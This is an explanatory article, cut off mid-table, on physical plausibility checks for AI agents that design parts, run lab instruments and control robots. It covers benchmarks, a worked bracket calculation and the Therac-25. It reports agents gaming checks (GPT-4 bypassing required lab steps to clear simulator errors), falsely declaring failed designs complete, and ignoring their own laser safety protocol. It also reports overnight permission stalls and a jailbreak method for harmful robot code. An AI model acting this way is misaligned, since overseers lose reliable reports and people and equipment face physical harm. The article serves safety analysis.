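# Physical plausibility checks for AI agents that control robots, laboratory equipment and engineering designs

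## What a physical plausibility check is

A physical plausibility check tests whether something that a person or machine proposes to do or build is within physical limits. Engineers have long run such checks on drawings, sensor readings and machine commands. The checks have become pressing in artificial intelligence because AI agents now write robot programs, operate laboratory instruments and design mechanical parts. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools or machines. A proposal is whatever the agent submits for a check, which can be a single command, a plan of several steps, a piece of control code or a design. A checker is the procedure that judges the proposal. It is called a gate if nothing can reach the hardware or the workshop without passing it.

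Software projects usually come with something similar, a test suite made up of small automatic tests. An agent that repairs software can run these tests after every edit, which takes little time or computing. Physical tasks come with no such tests, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of agents that write code for robots, laboratories and factory controllers. Someone has to build the check, and each real trial takes machine time and may break the machine.

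### From text to motion, chemistry and metal

A language model produces text, so other software has to turn its output into physical action. For a robot arm, the text is often a short Python program that calls one function to find a cup in the camera image and another to move the gripper there. Ordinary robot software then works out the joint angles, and motor controllers drive the joints. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a variant that checks the model's output before the arm moves. The model supplies several candidate motion targets, gripper commands and the expected result. A layer called Agent2Act tests whether the arm can physically make each movement, then executes the highest-ranked candidate that passes. If none passes, Agent2Act returns the reasons to the model, which tries again. Agent2Act also logs the model's proposals, the commands it issued and the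 observed outcomes separately, because the robot may not finish the job even if a command is executable.

In a laboratory, the text may be a script that controls a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured volumes between containers, or the lasers and electronics of a physics experiment. Li and colleagues describe a system for trapped-ion experiments that has a gate in the strict sense, because a command reaches the hardware only if it carries an authorization token tied to its exact contents. The system issues the token after the script has run in a hardware simulator without exceeding any device's limits, or after a human operator has approved the script.

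An agent's output goes through more steps before it becomes a manufactured part. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the agent starts from a written engineering brief and writes a program in CadQuery, a Python library for three-dimensional modelling. The program exports a STEP file, the standard format for exchanging such models. Other software then divides the solid into small pieces and calculates how it would stretch, bend, vibrate or buckle under load, a method called finite element analysis. The pipeline compares those results with the limits in the brief before the part is made.

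### Where a check can stand

A check can run before execution, during it, or on the result. Li and colleagues observe that the timing limits what a check can do. A check before execution can approve a proposal, reject it or rank it against others. A check during execution can stop the machine's movement or correct it. A full explanation of what went wrong requires the complete record, so it has to wait until the run is over.

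The early check can catch a problem before anything breaks, but it relies on a prediction. Suppose a checker approves an arm movement across an empty bench, and a minute later someone puts a beaker in the way. The approval was correct when the checker gave it, but the movement is no longer safe. For this reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that checking a plan cannot replace protection at the level of individual commands.

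A check during execution may detect the beaker, but it has very little time and few options. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes one such check for an arm working beside a person. The check permits an action only if the arm could still stop completely before the person could enter its range. Otherwise it stops the arm.

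Checking the result comes too late to prevent damage in that run, but it is the only one of these checks based on what actually happened. For a DNA assembly script, this means checking whether the robot produced the expected sequence. For a bracket, it means making one and hanging the weight on it.

### Feasible, safe, fit for purpose

People use "plausible" loosely to cover at least three questions, which often have different answers. A proposal is feasible if a machine or workshop can carry it out, given the geometry, forces, materials and limits of the equipment. It is safe if carrying it out does not lead to injury, damage or another named harm. It is fit for purpose if it does the job it was meant to do.

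Suppose a liquid-handling robot is instructed to add hydrochloric acid to household bleach. Both bottles are within reach, the volumes suit the pipette, and the receiving container is large enough. The robot can carry out the instruction, but the mixture gives off chlorine, a toxic gas. The checker needs information about the chemicals to detect this problem, because more detail about the robot's arm would not reveal it.

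A robot's action can achieve its purpose and still be unsafe. For example, a robot can put a coffee pot on the burner as instructed but hit another object on the way. Li and colleagues describe SafeVLA-Bench, which applies explicit safety rules to simulated robot runs. In one set of kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. Checking only the pot's final position would have passed all of them.

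The same survey gives an early laboratory example of feasibility without fitness. Researchers had GPT-4 write scripts for a liquid-handling robot and returned the errors from the manufacturer's simulator until the script ran cleanly. With one longer protocol, the model eliminated the errors by bypassing the required operations. The robot could have run that script from beginning to end without carrying out the experiment.

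Infeasibility sometimes prevents harm. Attackers can trick a language model into writing harmful robot code, but much of that code is harmless in practice because it calls functions that do not exist or requires movements the arm cannot make. An attack method called POEF, also in the survey by Li and colleagues, therefore includes its own executability checker to filter out code the robot cannot execute. So a checker that tests only feasibility and returns its reasons could make a dangerous proposal more dangerous.

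The vocabulary is not settled, so it helps to check what a given score measures. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of household planning, scores "feasibility", "physical plausibility" and "effectiveness" separately. Its feasibility score covers whether the plan uses objects commonly found in a home, while its plausibility score covers whether the actions would have their expected physical effects.

### A bracket worked by hand

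A flat steel bracket sticks out of a wall. It is 200 mm long, 20 mm wide and 5 mm thick, and it carries a load of 100 N (about the weight of a 10 kg object) at its free end. Will it hold?

The load tries to bend the bracket most strongly where it meets the wall. The bending moment there is force times distance, 100 N × 200 mm = 20,000 N·mm. A rectangular bar resists bending in proportion to its width and to the square of its thickness, and the relevant quantity, the section modulus, is width × thickness² ÷ 6. Here that gives 20 × 5² ÷ 6 = 83.3 mm³. Dividing the moment by the section modulus gives the greatest stress in the steel:

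20,000 ÷ 83.3 = 240 N/mm², or 240 megapascals (MPa).

The steel in this example has a yield strength of 250 MPa, the stress at which it starts to bend permanently. The safety factor is the yield strength divided by the stress, 250 ÷ 240 = 1.04. The specification requires 1.5, so the bracket does not meet it.

By this calculation, it would barely hold. But a load of 105 N instead of 100 N would raise the stress to 252 MPa, past the yield strength, and real loads and steel vary by more than 5%. Doubling the thickness to 10 mm makes the section four times as resistant and cuts the stress to 60 MPa.

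| Thickness | Greatest stress | Safety factor | Sag at the free end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 240 MPa | 1.04 | 6.4 mm |
| 6 mm | 167 MPa | 1.50 | 3.7 mm |
| 10 mm | 60 MPa | 4.17 | 0.8 mm |

(The sag assumes a typical stiffness for steel, an elastic modulus of 200 GPa.)

One extra millimetre is enough to meet the requirement, and it would be hard to see in a picture. The 5 mm version looks like a bracket, is a valid solid and exports without errors, and a workshop could make it in minutes. Son and colleagues make the same point with a harder design task, an off-road vehicle's tubular frame, which must have a buckling load factor of at least 1.5. The frame could closely match a reference shape and still contain a tube that buckles at a quarter of its rated load.

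The last column matters if the bracket has to hold, say, a camera that may not drop by more than 1 mm. The 6 mm bracket would be strong enough but would bend too far. Physics determines the stress, but people choose the safety margin, and more steel is not always better. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), which describes another design agent, sets a target safety factor of 2.0 to 5.0 and the goal of using as little material as possible. By that standard, the 6 mm bracket is too weak, the 10 mm one is acceptable, and a 20 mm slab, with a factor of nearly 17, would be overbuilt.

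### False accepts and false rejects

A checker can err by letting a bad proposal through (a false accept) or by blocking a good one (a false reject). The bracket example can illustrate both errors.

Suppose the 6 mm version has an 8 mm bolt hole through it right at the wall. The formula above assumes solid steel across the full width, so a checker that uses it still returns a safety factor of 1.50 and approves the design, which is a false accept. Only 12 mm of the width carries the load there, so the stress is about 278 MPa before counting the extra concentration at the edge of the hole, and the bracket bends. Now suppose the load on the original 5 mm bracket hangs 120 mm from the wall. The stress is 144 MPa and the safety factor is 1.74, which is fine, but a checker that always puts the load at the tip rejects the design. In both cases the arithmetic is right and the fault is modelling error,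 the difference between the checker's representation of the world and the world itself.

A stricter checker usually accepts fewer failures but rejects more successes. Li and colleagues report an experiment in which a model that judged clips of a robot's pick-and-place attempts accepted 26.1% of the failures. After the researchers tuned its instructions, it accepted none of the failures in those clips but recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

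Methods also differ in which errors they tend to make. The survey finds that, in studies that report the direction of error, learned judges of robot outcomes tend to mark failures as successes. Some mathematical methods are designed to err the other way. Wan and colleagues describe one that computes every position a robot might reach while following a plan, with a margin for control errors, and rejects the plan if any of those positions touches an obstacle. Because the computed region is larger than the real one, the method can reject a safe movement.

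A false reject seems less harmful than a false accept, because it only requires a retry, while a false accept may cause serious damage or injury. This is true only while the people around the machine continue to take its refusals seriously.

### Four kinds of checker

Imagine an arm that has to carry an open flask across a bench.

- A fixed limit is a number or rule set in advance, such as a maximum speed for the arm whenever it holds a flask.
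- A simulator is a program that computes from written physical equations what will happen, for instance whether the liquid slops over the rim; finite element analysis belongs here too.
- A learned world model is a neural network that predicts, from the data in its training, what follows from an action, perhaps as a short video of the flask arriving or tipping over.
- Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, as a stated model describes it, never breaks a stated rule, such as "the arm never enters the area where the technician stands".

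### Older practice, and the Therac-25

Cars used physical plausibility checks before AI agents did. They have checked their own sensors for decades, and the better checks test more than whether a reading falls within the sensor's range. A coolant thermometer that shows 90 °C is within range, but if the car has just spent the night parked in frost, the thermometer is almost certainly broken. The California Air Resources Board's *Proposed Regulation Order* on vehicle diagnostics calls this kind of test a rationality fault diagnostic, which verifies a signal within its normal range "when compared to all other available information".

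Formula SAE, a student racing competition, requires at least two sensors on the accelerator pedal. If their readings differ by more than 10% of the pedal's travel for more than 100 milliseconds, the car must immediately cut power to the motor or, in a petrol car, to the electronic throttle. Another rule treats an open throttle with the brakes on as implausible and requires a shutdown if the throttle does not close within a second. These rules test the signals that go into a controller, whereas a checker for an agent tests the agent's output. Both kinds of check need a second source of information to compare against.

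An interlock acts directly on a machine, preventing it from operating until a required condition holds. For example, a switch can keep a saw from starting while its guard is open. An interlock can be mechanical, electrical or a few lines of software, and the choice can matter a great deal.

The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed its history from lawsuits and regulators' files. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater, with a metal target and a filter in the beam's path, and a rotating turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical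 interlocks to enforce these settings. For the Therac-25, the company left out some of this hardware and relied on software for many of the checks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. Because of a timing fault in the software, a correction made that fast left the machine in a dangerous mixture of settings, but the screen showed the parameters as verified and the beam as ready. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180, and he died five months after the treatment.

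The check before execution passed a bad setup, and the measurement during execution was also wrong, because the radiation sensors had saturated and registered an enormous dose as a small one. The operator had good reason to ignore the warning, since malfunction messages were common and mostly harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and after so many needless stops, pressing "proceed" was routine.

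The case is especially useful because the older machine provides something close to a controlled comparison. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found the same software fault in his clinic's Therac-20. Before he found it, the machine had blown fuses and tripped its breakers whenever a new class of students arrived and edited the settings in unusual ways. The fault had killed patients on the newer machine, but it was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

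The company's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors. The changes it made after the accidents included a hardware circuit that cuts the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too high. Leveson and Turner concluded that designers should not "remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control", and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. They argued that software faults are much harder to find and that hardware, though not infallible, usually fails in fewer ways. About three decades later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the case, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

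## Generated designs that look right and do not work

In 2026 several research groups tested whether AI-designed mechanical parts would work. Each group assembled a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that are scored automatically. The scoring programs measured dimensions, simulated moving parts, calculated stresses or examined drawings. Nobody manufactured the parts, so the failures in these studies are only those that software found in the design files.

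### Gearboxes that do not turn

*CAD-bench* (Anonymous, 2026) has 17 tasks in four tiers. The easiest tier has simple solids such as a cube, and the two middle tiers have single parts such as brackets, flanges and screws. The top tier has assemblies whose parts have to work together, namely three gearboxes and a bolt with a matching nut.

The scoring program runs the agent's code and records whether the code produces a solid. It then takes measurements that depend on the task. For a screw, these include head diameter, socket depth and thread pitch. For a gearbox, the program loads the parts into Blender, a 3D graphics package with a physics simulator, and tests whether they transmit the required motion.

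Each design receives a score from 0 to 1. The overall score is a weighted average of the tier averages, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so an agent that did every static task perfectly and failed every functional one would score 60%. The best model with a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.9% overall. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4 mini and could run its code and revise the design, scored 67.7%.

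The team also ran the scoring program on designs with known faults. In one, the "rigid bridge", a solid piece joins the two axle holes where a pair of gears should be. It is a valid solid with plausible holes and roughly the right outer dimensions, but nothing can turn. It scored 0, while a working pair of gears scored 0.962. A general shape comparison would have been a poor substitute for these tests because it gave 0.34 to a flange missing all four bolt holes, which scored 0.18 on the full test. Even the full test is lenient in places, since a bolt and nut without threads still scored 0.41.

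The agents' results on the top tier show how little a valid solid proves:

| Task | Runs that produced a solid | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 84.4% | 31.6% |
| Compound gearbox | 71.9% | 13.8% |
| Bolt and nut | 93.8% | 7.1% |
| Right-angle gearbox | 96.9% | 4.0% |

These figures come from 32 runs in April 2026, all with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini. Most configurations ran only once, so small differences between them are unreliable, but the gap between the two columns is too large to be noise. A checker that only confirmed the file contained a solid would have accepted 31 of the 32 right-angle gearboxes.

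### Parts that collide or do not fit

Two parts of an assembly cannot occupy the same space, but a modelling program does not prevent an agent from drawing them that way. A chair leg that runs too far up into the seat looks fine in a picture because the seat hides its end. *MUSE* (Dong, Li and Wu, 2026) gave 15 language models detailed specifications for 106 objects, including chairs, tables and business card holders. Each model wrote one program per object. Of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, 81 ran and all 81 produced properly closed solids, but 17 failed the check for overlapping parts. GPT-4o, a much older model, failed that check in 25 of 39 cases.

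A part can also be sound on its own but fail to fit something else. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in October 2026 on tasks that use 26 professional engineering programs. One agent designed the lid of a microfluidic device, which moves tiny amounts of liquid through channels, and cut the channel from the wrong face. Another designed a mount for a circuit board and left 3.7 mm³ of material in a screw hole, where the limit was 0.1 mm³. That much material would form a cube about 1.5 mm on each side, which is easy to miss on a screen but could block the screw.

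### A frame that could fold

It is harder to see whether a design is strong enough than whether its parts fit together. Hephaestus-CCX, a benchmark by Son and colleagues (May 2026), contains 50 engineering briefs based on patents, suppliers' datasheets, engineering standards and student competitions. Twenty call for a single part and thirty for an assembly. The agent submits its model with labels marking which surfaces carry the load and which stay fixed, for use by CalculiX, a free finite element solver. A design passes only if it meets every requirement in the brief.

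The off-road vehicle frame from the previous section is one of these briefs. It calls for a single-seat frame of steel tube, 25.4 mm across with walls 3.05 mm thick, including reinforced joints, suspension tabs and engine mounts. The frame has to survive impacts of 4 to 6 G (multiples of the force of gravity), a rollover and a 3.5 G bump at the wheel hub. Son and colleagues turn this into six pass-or-fail requirements and print four of them:

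| Quantity | Limit | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Outside diameter of the main tubes | 25.4 mm | The wrong tube |
| Greatest stress in any tube, in four load cases | At most 246.7 MPa | Permanent bending |
| Movement at the driver's helmet, in two load cases | At most 25 mm | The frame shifting too far near the driver's head |
| Buckling load factor in a rollover | At least 1.5 | A tube folding sideways |

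The stress limit seems to include the same safety factor of 1.5 as the bracket in the previous section. This grade of cold-drawn steel typically has a yield strength of 370 MPa, and 370 ÷ 1.5 is 246.7.

Buckling needs a separate limit because a long tube can buckle at a stress too low to make it yield. For a straight tube that can pivot at both ends, the buckling load is π² × E × I ÷ L². E is the stiffness of the steel (200,000 N/mm²), L is the length, and I is the cross-section's resistance to bending, about 13,600 mm⁴ for this tube. A one-metre length buckles under about 27,000 N. If the agent leaves out the brace halfway along a two-metre member, the unsupported length doubles and the tube buckles under a quarter of that load, about 6,700 N. The stress at that load is only 31 MPa, roughly an eighth of the stress limit, so the frame would pass the stress requirement but could still collapse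 in a rollover.

Son and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at two levels of reasoning effort, on all 50 briefs. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement. The best configuration met 19.4% of the requirements on average. In an additional run with different agent software, GPT-5.5 passed one of the 50 briefs on the first attempt, so the agent software also affects the result.

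### What the solver's report repaired

Each agent then received a report of the requirements its design had failed and revised it once. Only one of the 400 revised designs passed. The average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points, but the change varied widely. GPT-5.5's share on assemblies rose from 8.3% to 39.2% at one effort setting, while Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on single parts at one of its settings.

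GPT-5.5 did better still when Son and colleagues let it make up to ten attempts at each brief, and 9 of the 50 designs eventually passed. This took 68 minutes per design on average, compared with about 10 minutes for two attempts. The score jumped twice. The first jump came when the agent began to receive a review based on 21 pictures of its design, including close-ups and see-through views. The second followed the sixth attempt, when the solver's report began to give the size of each shortfall and the load case or surface involved, instead of mostly listing which requirements passed and failed. The detail in a rejection therefore matters a lot when a checker is meant to help an agent improve.

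Some of the nine repairs were real engineering. The agent replaced a steel column that was too slender with a braced box with four main members, which held the load and stayed within the weight limit. A roll-protection frame was strong enough but far too heavy, so the agent rebuilt it with thinner members. It also cut the mass of a spacecraft panel from about 70 to 4.2 kg per square metre while keeping the panel's outline, and a picture of the surface would not show the change.

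Other repairs are less impressive. For a projectile launcher, the agent replaced a detailed mechanism with a simpler one-piece body that the solver could divide into small pieces more reliably. The new body met the limits on stress and movement, but it may not be able to launch a projectile, which those limits don't test. Three more designs, including the tube of an artificial leg, already had mostly correct physics and had failed because their files lacked names or mass values that the scoring program required. So not all nine passes came from making a design stronger or lighter, and the 400 failures probably include some sound structures with bad labels.

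Feedback also helped in an older study, *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on 101 design tasks from nine engineering fields. The best model, o3, passed 34.4% of them. On a subset of 71 tasks, it passed almost 60% after ten rounds in which it received its previous design and the test results. Every model still failed the analog circuit tasks after ten rounds.

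Pictures alone are less dependable feedback. In Son and colleagues' tests, the 21 views raised GPT-5.5's share of requirements met from 19.4% to 29.3%. But when Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a tool for viewing images of its own work, its score on tasks without a reference drawing fell from 48.1 to 41.5 out of 100. They point out that a picture can show a hole but not confirm its exact depth or angle, and that pictures can prompt unnecessary changes.

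### Valid shapes that a workshop cannot make

A solid can have the right shape and still be impossible to make by the intended method. A laser cutter cuts flat sheet, a milling machine's round cutter leaves rounded inside corners, and a 3D printer can only make parts that fit inside it. *MUSE* limits 3D-printed parts to 300 mm in each direction and requires laser-cut sheet to be less than 5 mm thick.

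Dong and colleagues applied such rules after testing whether the program ran and whether the geometry was valid. With GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, 82 of 106 programs ran and 73 gave valid geometry, but only 51 designs met the criterion for manufacture. The other 22 valid designs were unsuited to their material or process. Only 55 of the 73 met the criterion for joints, which requires that parts can connect as specified.

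The evidence on manufacture and assembly is weaker than a solver's calculation, because another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged both from drawings of each design. Its verdicts on single criteria had a correlation of 0.71 with those of human annotators (1 would be perfect agreement), who also worked from drawings. Gemini did not test the order of assembly, so a design could pass even if its last screw could not be reached.

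### Five kinds of failure

The failures in these studies fall into five broad kinds, and each calls for a different check.

| Failure | Example | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong interface | Material left in a screw hole | Measurement against the part that has to fit |
| Collision | Chair parts that overlap | Test for solids that share space |
| Insufficient strength | A frame tube that buckles | Finite element analysis |
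| No transmission of motion | A solid piece in place of gears | Simulation of the moving parts |
| Cannot be made | A printed part too big for the printer | Rules for the process and material |

One check can easily miss what another finds. The rigid bridge would probably do well in a strength calculation, because a solid piece is stronger than two gears that touch at a few teeth. Conversely, the simulation in *CAD-bench* treats every part as perfectly rigid, so a gearbox with teeth that would snap under load could still pass. Fixing one failure can also cause another. For example, thicker tubes can make a frame strong enough but leave no room for the engine.

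### Sound designs in the wrong form

Some low scores have little to do with physics. In *CAD-bench*, a perfect cube in the wrong position scores zero. In one *EngiWorld* task, an agent had to pull the end of a bar with a force of about 1,000 N. It entered a pressure of 11.1 MPa over a 30 × 3 mm face, which gives the same force, but the run failed because the task required the load as a force or displacement.

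Gao and colleagues also showed how much such demands can matter by setting four design tasks, each for a circuit-board enclosure or mount, in two versions. In one version, the agent had to use four named programs in a fixed order and deliver 18 files, and all 28 runs failed. In the other, it could use any software and had to deliver only the finished assembly, and 13 of 28 runs succeeded. One of the failed runs had submitted a 478-byte log file when the minimum was 500 bytes.

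Some of these are more than paperwork errors. In another task, a drawing lost its scale when the agent moved it from one program to the next, and the resulting part had the wrong proportions. A wrong label can also make a solver apply the load to the wrong surface, so its result is for a different problem. Still, we cannot tell from a checker's rejection rate alone how many designs would have failed in the workshop.

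### Newer models

Newer models have superseded those tested in *CAD-bench*, Hephaestus-CCX and *MUSE*, and no results for later models on *CAD-bench* or Hephaestus-CCX appear to be public. Scores on such tests can rise quickly. GPT-4o's final score on *MUSE* was 5.0%, while that of GPT-5.5, released about two years later, was 52.4%. The percentages from spring 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

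*EngiWorld* provides the most recent evidence, but its tasks are different, so the results can't be compared directly. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 out of 100 on 306 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6, though their makers have since released stronger models. On 33 tasks that required improving a design under engineering constraints, 169 of 231 runs scored zero, mostly because the design broke a constraint. No model scored above 12.5 on the 16 tasks that involved preparing instructions for machine tools.

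GPT-5.6 Sol had declared the job complete in 87% of its failed runs, and Claude Opus 5 in 74%. Without a separate checker, these two models, the strongest in the test, would have handed over most of their failed designs as finished work. One agent gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the circuit board and reported that it had met all the requirements. Weaker models more often ran out of turns, which makes it clear that the work is unfinished.

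### Failures outside the benchmarks

Little is on record about AI-generated designs that failed in real projects. CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a British scheme that collects safety concerns from engineers, does not appear to have published such a case. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because CROSS relies on voluntary reports, designers may not mention that they used AI, and court files or accident reports may contain cases that nobody has collected.

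Cases published by CROSS show how a bad design from ordinary design software can get through. Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228* describes 1.2-metre-high retaining walls by a designer who was not a qualified engineer and relied entirely on a computer program, which produced more than 40 pages of output. A chartered engineer checked the drawings and calculations at a surveyor's request and concluded that the walls could overturn. The designer had miscalculated the bending moment, the same quantity that governed the steel bracket.

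The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports* describes a 2017 case in which software generated drawings of an eight-storey building from a digital model and left out several columns. Nobody caught the error before construction. Checking software can also be wrong. In April 2026, CROSS (2026) reported that a structural analysis program contained incorrect properties for a steel section. Any design that used that section could have received a false accept, whether a person or a machine produced it.

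The Institution of Structural Engineers warns in its guidance that language models are "not capable of reliably performing calculations" and advises engineers to specify which responsibilities stay with people. Arithmetic may be the smaller part of the problem, especially now that agents can use a program to do calculations. When Guo and colleagues classified the errors of three models from 2025, mistakes in computation made up only 6% to 9% of them. Gaps in engineering knowledge accounted for about a third and broken constraints for another 25% to 36%, so a reviewer who only repeated the calculations would have missed most of the errors.

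## Laboratory and robot plans that go wrong

When an agent runs equipment, its mistakes take effect immediately, whereas a bad design has no physical effect until someone makes the part. Each action changes the conditions for the next one, so a wrong response to a small fault can make the fault worse.

### Bubbles in a protein assay

Genentech, a biotechnology company, had Claude automate a BCA assay, a routine measurement of how much protein a sample contains. The assay needs a liquid-handling robot, a robotic arm and a plate reader, which optically measures the liquid in a plate's small wells. Claude controlled them through the Model Hardware Standard, a common interface for instruments that its developer, Anthropic, announced in August 2026.

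Claude's task was to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a thicker solution of bovine serum albumin, a protein from cow's blood. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, which summarises reports from Genentech and other early users, Claude settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution. Genentech's experts found both values reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip.

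Claude did much worse with bubbles, which form easily in thick solutions. When a bubble caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the failure was physical and not a software bug. Once they told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run.

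*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that the retry aggravated the condition that had caused the error. A failed attempt to draw up a foaming liquid changes the liquid. The retry would have been a sensible response to many software errors. If a program cannot reach a server, the cause is often temporary, and the failed attempt usually changes nothing. A second attempt takes little time, and different settings may help if the cause is unknown. A missed pipette tip is similar, because it usually stays in the rack.

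A retry that finally ran without an error could have been worse than one that failed, because the robot might have finished the assay and returned a wrong protein concentration. Bubbles change the volume that the pipette draws up and can distort the plate reader's measurement. A checker that tested only reach, volume and speed would not have blocked any of the retries. To catch the problem, it would have needed a record of what had already happened in that well.

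Another early user, Tetsuwan Scientific, handled bubbles more successfully. A camera detected them in a tube of reagent, and the system proposed removing them by spinning the liquid in a centrifuge. A person had to carry the plate to the centrifuge and back. Tetsuwan's camera had identified the physical problem, whereas at Genentech Claude had to interpret an error code. The two systems differed in other ways too, so the camera may not fully explain the better result.

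### A laser that looked locked

QuEra builds quantum computers that control atoms with lasers, and each laser has to hold an extremely precise frequency. A disturbance can push a laser to a neighbouring frequency, where it settles and appears to be locked correctly. To fix this, an expert moves a coarse control past a threshold, eases it back, and compares the wavelength with an absolute reference. This takes 5 to 10 minutes, and the expert sometimes has to drive to the laboratory at night to do it.

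QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a recovery script by running its own experiments on a test laser. QuEra tried the script on seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each. The script restored the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%) and took 14 seconds or less even for the hardest kind. An earlier hand-written script had worked about 58% of the time. In the five failures, the new script correctly reported that it had not recovered the laser, and QuEra traced all five to one condition of the test equipment.

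The 99.3% success rate is for a fixed program that runs without Claude. Claude's judgement while developing the program was less reliable. A laser expert stopped it more than once from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong. According to noze, Claude also could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware, because it understood the equipment only through its software.

Claude also stopped to ask permission before any action it rated as even slightly risky. Nobody was there to answer at night, so some experiments waited until morning. QuEra's team preferred too much caution to too little, which is understandable because the agent controlled about $700,000 of equipment. Still, losing a night matters when the agent is meant to work overnight.

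Trial and error suited this job because most mistakes were easy to undo, unlike a well full of foam. In a later project, Claude adjusted twelve settings that affect how steadily the laser holds its frequency. It ran about 12,500 evaluations, and whenever a setting broke the frequency lock, the system detected this and restored the previous one.

### Knowing a hazard and planning around it

A model can know a safety rule and still write a plan that breaks it, so knowledge and planning need separate tests. LabSafety Bench (Zhou et al., 2024) mainly tests knowledge. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, plus 3,128 open-ended questions about identifying hazards or predicting the consequences of unsafe acts in 404 laboratory situations. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Those models are now old, and the benchmark does not test robot planning.

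In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge and planning separately. They took pictures with a robot's head, torso and wrist cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, and wrote 164 tasks for these scenes. Some tasks are harmless, while others require the robot to stop and alert someone or to refuse. In one test, 33 models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a second test, the models had to identify the hazards themselves, rate the risk and write a plan. People with relevant training took the same tests.

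| | Multiple-choice score | Plans that matched the experts' | High-risk tasks rated too low | Overall safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0% | 85.4% | 5.5% | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 50.0% | 32.9% | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 42.1% | 22.9% | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 41.5% | 26.5% | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 32.9% | 28.6% | 41.7 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have the same multiple-choice score, but their safety scores differ by almost ten points, which a test of knowledge alone would not have shown.

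The overall score probably makes the models look worse than they are. It averages ten measures, several of which compare the model's list of hazards with one written by human annotators. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors the annotators listed, but only 42% of the factors it named were on their list. Some of the extra warnings may have been reasonable, and a plan can differ from the experts' plan and still be safe. Such differences are less likely to account for the results in the third column, where even Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models listed on this measure, rated nearly a quarter of the high-risk tasks as less dangerous than they were.

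Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 perform. No robot carried out the plans, so the results also don't show whether an agent would follow a good plan after writing one.

### A good protocol, ignored

In *I Gave Claude a Laser*, an experimental physicist gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, a light meter and control of a real power supply connected to a small laser diode. Such a diode glows weakly below a threshold current, in this case about 12 milliamps (mA), and emits a laser beam above it. Claude had to estimate the threshold without crossing it.

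In six runs, Claude first had to write a protocol. The protocols were detailed and mostly correct, but Claude followed none of them. In one, Claude recommended smaller steps as the light increased and noted that a jump to milliwatts (mW) would suggest the diode had started to lase. It then set the current to 50 mA as its first step and measured 10.3 mW. In another run, it began at 20 mA, measured 6.14 mW and took that as the baseline. The diode lased in five of the runs, and Claude avoided this in the sixth only by accident.

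Stronger warnings, including one about the eyes of people in the room, did not help. The physicist counted only one of 13 runs as a real success. In that run, the prompt gave the right voltage, the usual range of thresholds and a limit of 0.5 mW. Claude raised the current in steps of 1 mA, then in smaller ones, and stopped at 0.385 mW. In another run, the prompt gave the voltage and the limit but not the range, and Claude crossed the threshold three times.

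This small experiment used one old model, but it shows how a checker that reads only the protocol could make a false accept. The protocol deserved approval, but the first command violated it. To catch this, a gate would have to compare each command with the approved protocol, which is possible only if the protocol contains definite numbers.

### From a safe plan to an unsafe movement

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage at which household robots' plans become unsafe. They wrote safety rules, such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off", in a logical notation that software can check. They first tested whether models could translate the rules from English into this notation, then checked the models' written plans against the rules, and finally checked the actions of simulated robots. A later revision added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and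 Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that were safe and reached the goal | Simulated runs that were safe and reached the goal |
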